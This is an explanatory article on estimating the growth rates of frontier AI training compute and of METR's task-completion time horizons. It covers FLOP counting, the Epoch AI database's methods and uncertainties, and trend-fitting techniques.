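# Estimating the doubling times of frontier training compute and of AI task-completion time horizons

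## What the two doubling times measure

The doubling times of training compute and of the 50% time horizon are two widely used estimates of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and it is an input to AI development. The 50% time horizon is a measure of output. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the finished model can complete about half the time. Both quantities have grown roughly exponentially for years, so a doubling time can summarize how fast each is growing.

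### Training compute

To train a model, a developer runs a very large amount of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a measure of speed. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model to take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The largest training run known by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

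The standard estimate of the trend in frontier training compute comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Its database covers more than 3,000 models. Epoch AI uses the developer's published compute figure where there is one. Otherwise its staff estimate the figure from the model's design and training data, or from the chips used and the length of the training run. Even the records that Epoch AI marks "confident" may be off by a factor of three. The trend is for frontier models, which the database defines as those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released.

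Forecasters track training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to perform better, and because outsiders can measure what drives its growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* attributes the growth to more chips working in parallel, longer training runs and better chips. Each of these has a price and a supply chain, so forecasters can ask whether there will be enough money, electricity and chips for the next doubling. But compute is only an input. A developer who finds a more efficient training method can reach the same performance with fewer operations, and the FLOP count won't reflect that improvement.

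### The 50% time horizon

Measuring the output is harder. For years companies reported progress as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Once models get nearly everything right, a benchmark is saturated and stops being informative. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, observed that saturation was happening faster with each new benchmark. Benchmarks also provided no common scale for models far apart in ability. GPT-2 (2019) would score about zero on a test hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), and a test easy enough for GPT-2 would be trivial for Claude.

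Kwa and West chose to express AI ability in units of human time. They work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes as a 30-person group that split off from another AI safety organisation in 2023. METR pays skilled professionals to do timed tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act over many steps, then attempt each task several times. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one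 half. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025.

The time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), although some quick jobs are very hard. The paper's explanation is that agents seem to fail more from having to string many steps together than from lacking the skill for any one step.

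A scale in minutes has no maximum, which makes it attractive for forecasting, but once a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR can no longer tell how much further its ability reaches. METR (2026) therefore raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in its Time Horizon 1.1 suite. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

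The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around saturation in another way, by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. It draws on more evidence than METR's suite does, but as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, its points correspond to nothing outside the index, whereas most people have some idea what a two-hour task is. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers METR's the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin quotes and disputes this judgment in *Against the METR graph* because he thinks the tasks are too contrived to tell us much about work. Even a perfect estimate of the doubling time would not answer his objection, which is about what the horizon represents.

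### Doubling times and yearly factors

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every D days, then after t days it stands at

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/D)

Growth like this is hard to read on an ordinary chart, where the early values lie flat along the bottom and the last few shoot up. A logarithmic scale fixes that by giving every doubling the same height, so the step from 2 seconds to 4 seconds is as tall as the step from 2 hours to 4. In symbols, taking the logarithm to base 2 of both sides gives

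log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/D

This is a straight line in t with slope 1/D. A straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore means a constant doubling time, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is shrinking, which forecasters call superexponential growth.

Setting t to 365 days gives the yearly growth factor g, and solving for D gives the way back:

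g = 2^(365/D)

D = 365 · log 2 / log g

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. The doubling time is therefore log₁₀ 2 / log₁₀ 5 = 0.301 / 0.699 = 0.431 years, or 5.2 months. Epoch AI also gives the growth rate as 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, which is log₁₀ 5 rounded.

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. That is 365/207 = 1.76 doublings a year, so horizons grew by a factor of 2^1.76, or about 3.4, each year. METR found a doubling time of 89 days when it used the larger suite and only the models released since 2024. At that rate, horizons double 4.1 times a year and grow by a factor of about 17.

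Doubling times are easy to misjudge because growth compounds. Over three years, a doubling time of 207 days multiplies the horizon by 39, while one of 89 days, a bit less than half as long, multiplies it by about 5,000.

Compute grew 5× a year and the horizon 3.4×, but comparing these rates means little because one measures operations and the other human minutes. Doublings of the horizon may also not be equivalent to one another. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task was for the models. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. They conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. One of the original paper's main authors also warned in a later note for METR that a doubled horizon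 does not mean a model can take over twice as much work. The model may need help half as often, but its failures on longer tasks will probably be more complicated, and fixing each one will take a person more time.

### Trend lines and their uncertainty

Real models do not fall exactly on a line, so the analyst has to choose the line that fits them best, usually by least squares. Each model is a point on a graph, with its release date on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its horizon (or its compute) on the vertical axis. The best line is the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Because the vertical axis is logarithmic, a miss by a factor of two counts the same whether the model's horizon is 2 seconds or 2 hours. The slope of the best line gives the doubling time.

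The doubling time is better estimated from all the models than from the first and last alone. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings in about 2,250 days. Those two models alone imply a doubling every 193 days, while the fit to all the models gives 207 days. Part of the difference is due to o3, which Kwa and colleagues found to lie clearly above the long-run trend. In an estimate from two endpoints, anything unusual about the last model directly changes the estimated growth rate.

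The 207-day doubling time is an estimate from a limited number of models and tasks, and a different set would have given a different answer. A confidence interval indicates how much the estimate might vary. A 95% interval is a range produced by a method that, if repeated many times on fresh data, would contain the true value about 95 times in 100. Here the interval is 166 to 240 days, which corresponds to growth of 4.6× to 2.9× a year, since a shorter doubling time means faster growth. For training compute, Epoch AI gives a range of 4× to 6× a year, or a doubling every 6.0 to 4.6 months. But that is a 90% interval, which is narrower than a 95% interval on the same data, so the widths of the two ranges are not directly comparable.

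METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates how much the doubling time depends on the choice of tasks without building new suites. In its basic form, each round draws 170 tasks at random from the 170 in the original suite, returning each to the pool after drawing it, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates every model's horizon, the trend line and the doubling time. METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws groups of similar tasks, then tasks within the groups, then individual attempts. The middle 95% of the doubling times from 10,000 rounds form the interval. Because a bootstrap only redraws tasks already in the suite, the interval doesn't widen to account for ways the whole suite may differ from real work.

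The horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with an interval that Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports as 5 to 66 hours. The trend can still be fairly certain because, according to Kwa and colleagues, the errors are largely shared across models. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, all the models score too high, and the trend line moves up without changing its slope.

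### What a two-hour horizon means

A model's two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This human time serves as a measure of difficulty, and the time the model takes does not enter the calculation. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The time horizon is commonly misread as the length of time a model can keep working. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, a newsletter for investors, presented METR's chart as evidence that AI has been "doubling the amount of time it can stay on task". A model could run unattended for a week and still have a ten-minute horizon, if the longest tasks it got right half the time were ones that take people ten minutes. Completing many short tasks does not lengthen the horizon either. METR counts a thousand separate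 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up and finish within the hour.

A two-hour horizon describes performance on METR's tasks, which come from a few technical fields and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a second mistake is to assume that the model can do any job a person finishes in two hours. The people who set the times had never seen the projects before, so two hours is what a new hire or a freelancer would need; someone who knows the code might take far less. The horizon can also vary widely between kinds of work. According to a note written for METR, its researchers found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. When METR's chart reached 16 hours in May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*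 that a model at that level cannot do most of the things people do in 16 hours, such as watching a new film and discussing it sensibly.

Marcus also calls 50% a low bar, and it is for anyone hoping to hand over work. In the original paper, the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The 50% describes tasks of a given length as a group, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

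### From measurements to a forecast

Both trends are estimated by measuring each model, fitting a trend, stating the uncertainty, and then extrapolating. Measuring compute means reconstructing training runs from whatever developers disclose, while measuring horizons requires timing people on tasks and having AI models attempt them repeatedly. The order of the steps matters because an error can leave one step unaffected and still distort a later one. If METR's horizons were all ten times too long, the slope and the doubling time would be unchanged, so the fitted line would not reveal the error. But the forecast dates would be too early. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so the dates would be off by almost 23 months with a doubling time of 207 days, or about 10 months with one of 89 days.

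## Estimating the compute of a single training run

The trend in training compute depends on estimates for individual models, and most developers do not publish their models' compute. Epoch AI's database has a compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%), according to *Records*, the guide to the database's fields. When a developer has published no figure, Epoch AI's staff prefer to count the operations in training rather than calculate compute from the chips used and the training time, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. If they can do neither, they infer compute from the model's benchmark scores or cost.

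### Counting from parameters and data

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most of these models,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the developer goes through the same data twice, each token counts twice. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how a change in each parameter would have changed the error. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, or about four per parameter.

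The rule applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameters are divided into groups called experts and each token passes through only a few of them, so only the parameters a token uses, called active parameters, count. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts the model's training compute at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would have given 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 31 times too high.

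### Counting from hardware

The other direct method starts from the chips:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into training the model. Large runs typically reach 30% to 50%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Epoch AI's example is iGPT-L, a version of the 2020 image model ImageGPT. OpenAI had disclosed that training it took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumes that the chips used 16-bit numbers, at which a V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second, and that utilisation was 30%. This gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can because this method relies on such assumptions. Its database has a utilisation figure for only 63 models.

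### Llama 3.1 405B worked both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, for anyone to try both methods. The model is dense. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, gives its size as 405 billion parameters and its training data as 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta states the same total, though this is weak confirmation because Meta may well have used the same rule.

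For the hardware count, Meta's documentation, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page reproduces, gives 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations a second) in BF16, a 16-bit number format. The speeds that Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, copied from a talk about Meta's training runs range from 380 to 430 teraFLOP/s per chip in different set-ups, or 38% to 43% of the peak. At 40%,

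30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 16% above the first answer. A little over half of the gap comes from operations that the 6 in the rule leaves out. When a model processes a token, it also compares it with other tokens in the same passage, a step called attention, and part of that arithmetic involves no parameters. NVIDIA's operation count for this model includes it and comes to 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for every 8,192 tokens. Over 15.6 trillion tokens that makes 4.1 × 10^25, or 9% more than the simple rule. (NVIDIA's working has a slip in it: it uses 16 for a design detail of the attention step that Meta's paper gives as 8. Correcting this lowers the total by about 1%.)

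The remaining 6% is harder to explain. Meta's chip-hours cover the total time needed to train the model, so they probably include work beyond the 15.6 trillion tokens, such as the later stage that extended the length of text the model can handle. Utilisation may also have averaged less than 40%. At 380 teraFLOP/s per chip, the hardware count would be 4.2 × 10^25, which would close most of the remaining gap.

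A wrong input can cause a much larger error. Many specification sheets list the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s in BF16. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, that figure is with sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and ordinary speeds are half as high. Using a utilisation figure from elsewhere is also risky. NVIDIA reached 54% with the same model, but in a short benchmark on 2,304 chips, whereas Meta used up to 16,384.

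| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| NVIDIA's operation count, including attention | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 989 teraFLOP/s, 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 989 teraFLOP/s, 54% utilisation | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 1,979 teraFLOP/s, 40% utilisation | 8.8 × 10^25 |

The hardware method sometimes gives the lower estimate. For Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from hardware and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from parameters and tokens.

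### Statements, spending and benchmark scores

When a developer publishes neither set of inputs, Epoch AI relies on other information the company has disclosed. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which had 33 entries in mid-2025, includes several such estimates. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which implies 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP given Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. But Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10^25 for its previous model, which Inflection-2.5 outperformed, so Epoch AI used the higher figure. For Mistral Large, it combined the known training cost with the price of renting chips. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI derives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

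When benchmark scores are the only evidence of a model's training compute, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute it knows. It finds the compute at which each curve reaches the unknown model's score, then takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third too low, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6.

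These errors are probably larger for newer models. Developers get more performance out of each operation as methods improve, so a curve fitted to older models will tend to overestimate the compute used to train newer ones. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way for that reason. It also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the extra computation at that stage changes how scores relate to training compute. An analyst studying how benchmark scores depend on compute has to drop all estimates made this way, because they were calculated by assuming a relationship between the two.

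An estimate based on benchmark scores can also be too low if a model does badly for its size, and this may have happened with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, three times its figure for GPT-4, and apparently based this estimate on benchmark scores. But Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the team had to train across several clusters and was "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant compute relative to GPT-4, the target was about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

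### Confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each record one of three grades, which it defines as 90% confidence intervals:

| Grade | Stated error | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | published figures, or an estimate with one mild assumption |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | an important detail is ambiguous |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | plausible ranges for unreported inputs |

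A single grade covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects whichever is least certain. A hardware estimate that lacks only the utilisation can still be graded Confident, because the plausible range of 30% to 50% is narrow. Epoch AI illustrates the middle grade with MedBERT, whose developers reported a week of training on one V100 but not the number format, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

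GPT-4 is an example of a Speculative record, because its figure comes from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Taken literally, the grade's factor of 31 either way would put GPT-4's training compute between 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Llama 2 70B's, and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Grok 4's. Both ends are hard to believe, so for any one model the grade is more useful as a description of the evidence than as an error bar.

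### Which models count as notable

The database accepts any AI model that has reliable documentation, learns from data and has actually been through training. About 30% of the entries are also marked as notable, and many compute trends use only these. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
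- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a task of real interest, normally shown on a recognised benchmark
- comparable historical significance
- a decision by Epoch AI's staff that it is as notable as the others

When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to include the one that took the most compute.

Epoch AI's definitions vary between pages. The database's FAQ lists the citation threshold as 1,000, and the guide to the fields defines frontier models as the top five by training compute, not the top ten. Anyone fitting a trend to the downloaded file should therefore rank the models by compute themselves rather than rely on the "frontier" label.

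### What is hard to count

Epoch AI's figure covers only the run that produced the final model. It excludes failed runs and experiments, which can use more compute than the final run. Media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

It is also becoming less clear what to count within the final run. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then improve it in a second stage called post-training. Post-training increasingly involves reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Pretraining used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, so an estimate could ignore post-training. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training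 compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for reinforcement learning is growing tenfold every four months.

A count from pretraining tokens misses all of this. Adding the number of tokens the model produced during reinforcement learning would not be enough to calculate the compute, because producing a token takes only the forward pass, or two operations per parameter, and the model may not learn from every attempt. Epoch AI's documentation is inconsistent about whether training compute includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Its guide to the fields defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, while its page on estimation puts fine-tuning in a separate column.

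The problem is older than language models. Most of the compute for the Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero went into simulating the games they trained on. Epoch AI treated both as outliers when it studied the growth of frontier models.

Developers now also use large models to write training text for smaller ones (synthetic data), or train small models to imitate large ones (distillation). Epoch AI has raised the question of whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's, but has not settled it. Meta, for example, used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its smaller models during post-training. The usual rule gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter version, and adding the 405B model's compute would make that figure more than 50 times larger. Any total for both models would then count the 405B model's compute twice.

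Number precision also complicates the estimate. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, though the H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second. In NVIDIA's benchmark on 2,304 chips, training Llama 3.1 405B on a trillion tokens would take 24.8 days in the 16-bit format BF16 and 15.7 days in the 8-bit format FP8. The count from parameters and tokens is the same in both formats, but someone who works from chip-hours and guesses the wrong format will use a peak speed that is off by a factor of two. Developers who switch to smaller formats can also do more FLOP with the same chips, so part of any growth in the count may come from lower precision.

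### Closed models of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has disclosed less about its training compute over time. It published the chip time for ImageGPT in 2020, but outsiders had to estimate GPT-4's compute from second-hand reports in 2023, and Epoch AI has given no estimate for o3, released in 2025. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list of training runs above 10^25 FLOP have no figure. Epoch AI included them because they perform well and their developers have enough chips. It rated nine of the other 25 estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

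For closed models released in the first half of 2025, Epoch AI had the following:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | training time, hardware and statements by xAI |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (probably 0.5 to 2 × 10^26) | comparison with other models |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | apparently benchmark scores |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | comparison with other models |
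| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 (1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26) | comments on cost |
| GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 | none | |

Data on the largest training runs is even sparser for 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run. It is unclear from public data whether nobody had trained a larger model in those fourteen months or somebody had and outsiders couldn't tell. This makes it hard to estimate whether growth has slowed.

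### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Sometimes outsiders can rank two models without being able to put a number on either. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI concluded the next month that it had very likely taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had taken about 100 times the compute of the one before. To continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

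Epoch AI attributes this to post-training improving performance much more for the same compute than it had before. From around September 2024, researchers had methods for reasoning models that made tripling post-training compute help at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, and the new methods could match it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

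That explains how OpenAI could make a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was short of time. Post-training a larger model requires more experiments, each slower and more expensive. It also requires more high-quality training tasks than OpenAI had ready. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

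This outsiders' reconstruction is plausible, but it depends on counting only the final run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The ranking would also reverse if GPT-4.5 had generated training data for GPT-5 and its compute were counted towards GPT-5's total.

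In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs were growing fivefold each year. GPT-5 was an extreme case of this pattern. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform their rivals. So the models that define the compute trend are often not the ones that set time-horizon records. Epoch AI expected the compute gap between the two groups to narrow with GPT-6, because post-training would soon be too large a share of total compute to keep growing so much faster than the rest.

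## Fitting the growth rate of frontier training compute

Published doubling times for training compute range from 3.4 months to about 10 months. The analysts all fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute, so most of the variation comes from which models they included and which years they covered. Some also tested whether the growth rate had changed partway through.

### Choosing the models

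An analyst can include every notable model or only the largest ones. Epoch AI found that from 2010 to May 2024, training compute grew 4.1x a year (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x) for notable models and 5.3x a year (4.9x to 5.7x) for frontier models. The rate for notable models describes the field as a whole, including many small academic models, so the frontier rate is more useful for judging how large the biggest training runs will become.

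A model counts as frontier if it was in the top ten by training compute at its release, and it stays in the data after larger models overtake it. The choice of ten makes little difference, since the growth rate was between 5.2x and 5.4x a year for every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20. In a separate analysis of models released since 2018, Epoch AI found growth of 4.2x a year, with no significant difference between the top 5, 10 and 15. Starting in 2017 or 2019 gave similar results.

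A different kind of rule for selecting frontier models can change the result much more. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, classed a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models released around the same time. They chose this threshold to match the large-scale models they had already picked out by eye. When Epoch AI applied this older definition to its 2024 data, the estimate of frontier growth fell from 5.3x to 3.7x a year. One weakness of the older rule is that adding small models to the database lowers the average and so changes which models count as large, which doesn't happen with a top-ten rule.

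Following one type of model can also mislead. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer design that language models now use, and May 2024, but these models started well below the largest systems in other fields and were catching up. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed around mid-2020 to 5.0x a year (3.1x to 7.3x). For OpenAI's main GPT models alone, Epoch AI estimated 10.9x a year, with a wide interval (4x to 63x) because there were only five models.

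### A worked example

The table behind a chart of notable models by Epoch AI, which runs to September 2025, contains enough data to try the fit by hand. Starting with GPT-3, ten models in it set a new record for training compute:

| Model | Release date | Training compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 23.49 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | August 2021 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 23.57 |
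| FLAN 137B | September 2021 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 24.30 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 24.40 |
| Minerva | June 2022 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 24.43 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 25.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 25.34 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 25.70 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 26.54 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 26.70 |

If t is the number of years since GPT-3's release, the least-squares line is

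log₁₀ (training compute) = 23.21 + 0.680 t

The slope of 0.680 orders of magnitude a year means that compute grows by a factor of 10^0.680, or 4.8x, a year and doubles every 5.3 months. The standard formula for the error of a slope gives a 90% interval of 3.8x to 6.0x a year. The growth rate is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5x a year (4x to 6x) for frontier language models since 2020.

A line through GPT-3 and Grok 4 alone would give growth of 4.2x a year. This is lower than the fitted rate because GPT-3 used almost twice the compute that the fitted line gives for May 2020.

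The textbook formula assumes that each model's distance from the line is independent of the others, which is not true here. Each record has to exceed the last, and Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google trained further, so the two share most of their compute and any error in estimating it. Epoch AI usually uses a bootstrap instead, redrawing the list of models 1,000 times. This drops the textbook assumptions about how the points scatter, but it still treats related models as separate evidence. Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied every compute figure by a random number between ½ and 2 in each redraw, to allow for errors in the estimates.

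### The choice of period

A longer period reduces the uncertainty for two reasons: it usually contains more models, and a given scatter tilts a long line less than a short one. If n models are spread evenly over T years and typically miss the line by s orders of magnitude, the standard error of the slope is roughly

√12 × s / (T × √n)

If models are released at a steady rate, halving the period also halves the number of models, so the standard error of the growth rate increases by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Epoch AI found growth of 4.4x a year for notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. This interval is too wide to show whether growth had sped up or slowed down.

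Moving the end date can also change the central estimate. Using only models from 2010 to June 2020, Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates would have given between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model in March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, used about 2 × 10^25. By July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, the two predictions would have been 1.2 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^27, a fiftyfold range, and the actual figure again fell between them.

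Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of its 2024 results, partly because those rates connect GPT-3 to later models quite well. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the date of GPT-4 and 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the date of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Both models were already in the data, so this was not a test on unseen models.

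### Testing for a change of slope

A single straight line gives the average growth rate over the whole period, which may differ from the current rate. To check whether the rate had changed, Epoch AI compared the straight line with three alternatives. A kinked line has two segments with different slopes that meet at some date. A broken line also allows a jump between the segments. A hyperbolic curve keeps getting steeper. For the kinked and broken lines, the program tries different dates and keeps the date that gives the best fit.

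A line with an extra bend will always fit the data at least as well as a straight one, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. Epoch AI's main measure is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the analyst fits, n is the number of models, and L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting line. A lower score is better. With 100 models, each extra quantity adds 4.6 points to the score, so it is worth including only if it improves the fit by more than that.

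For frontier models, the kinked line had a BIC 21 points lower than the straight line's, and its BIC was lower in every bootstrap sample. Growth after the kink was 4.2x a year (3.6x to 4.9x). The best estimate for the date of the kink was January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. (Epoch AI calls this an 80% interval in its main text and a 90% interval in its appendix.) The hyperbolic curve did much worse than the straight line, so these data show no sign of superexponential growth at the frontier.

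The evidence for a slowdown is weaker under cross-validation, a second test that fits each line to nine-tenths of the models and predicts the rest. Adding the kink reduced the average squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and both lines typically miss a model's compute by a factor of about five. The choice between them still matters for a forecast, because over five years, growth of 5.3x a year produces 3.2 times as much compute as growth of 4.2x a year.

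The size of the slowdown also depends on whether the analyst leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the two outliers from 2017, and on whether the line may jump:

| Frontier growth after the change of slope | Kinked line | Broken line |
|---|---|---|
| Without the two AlphaGo systems | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |
| With them | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) |

With the two systems in, the line climbs faster up to 2017 and more slowly afterwards.

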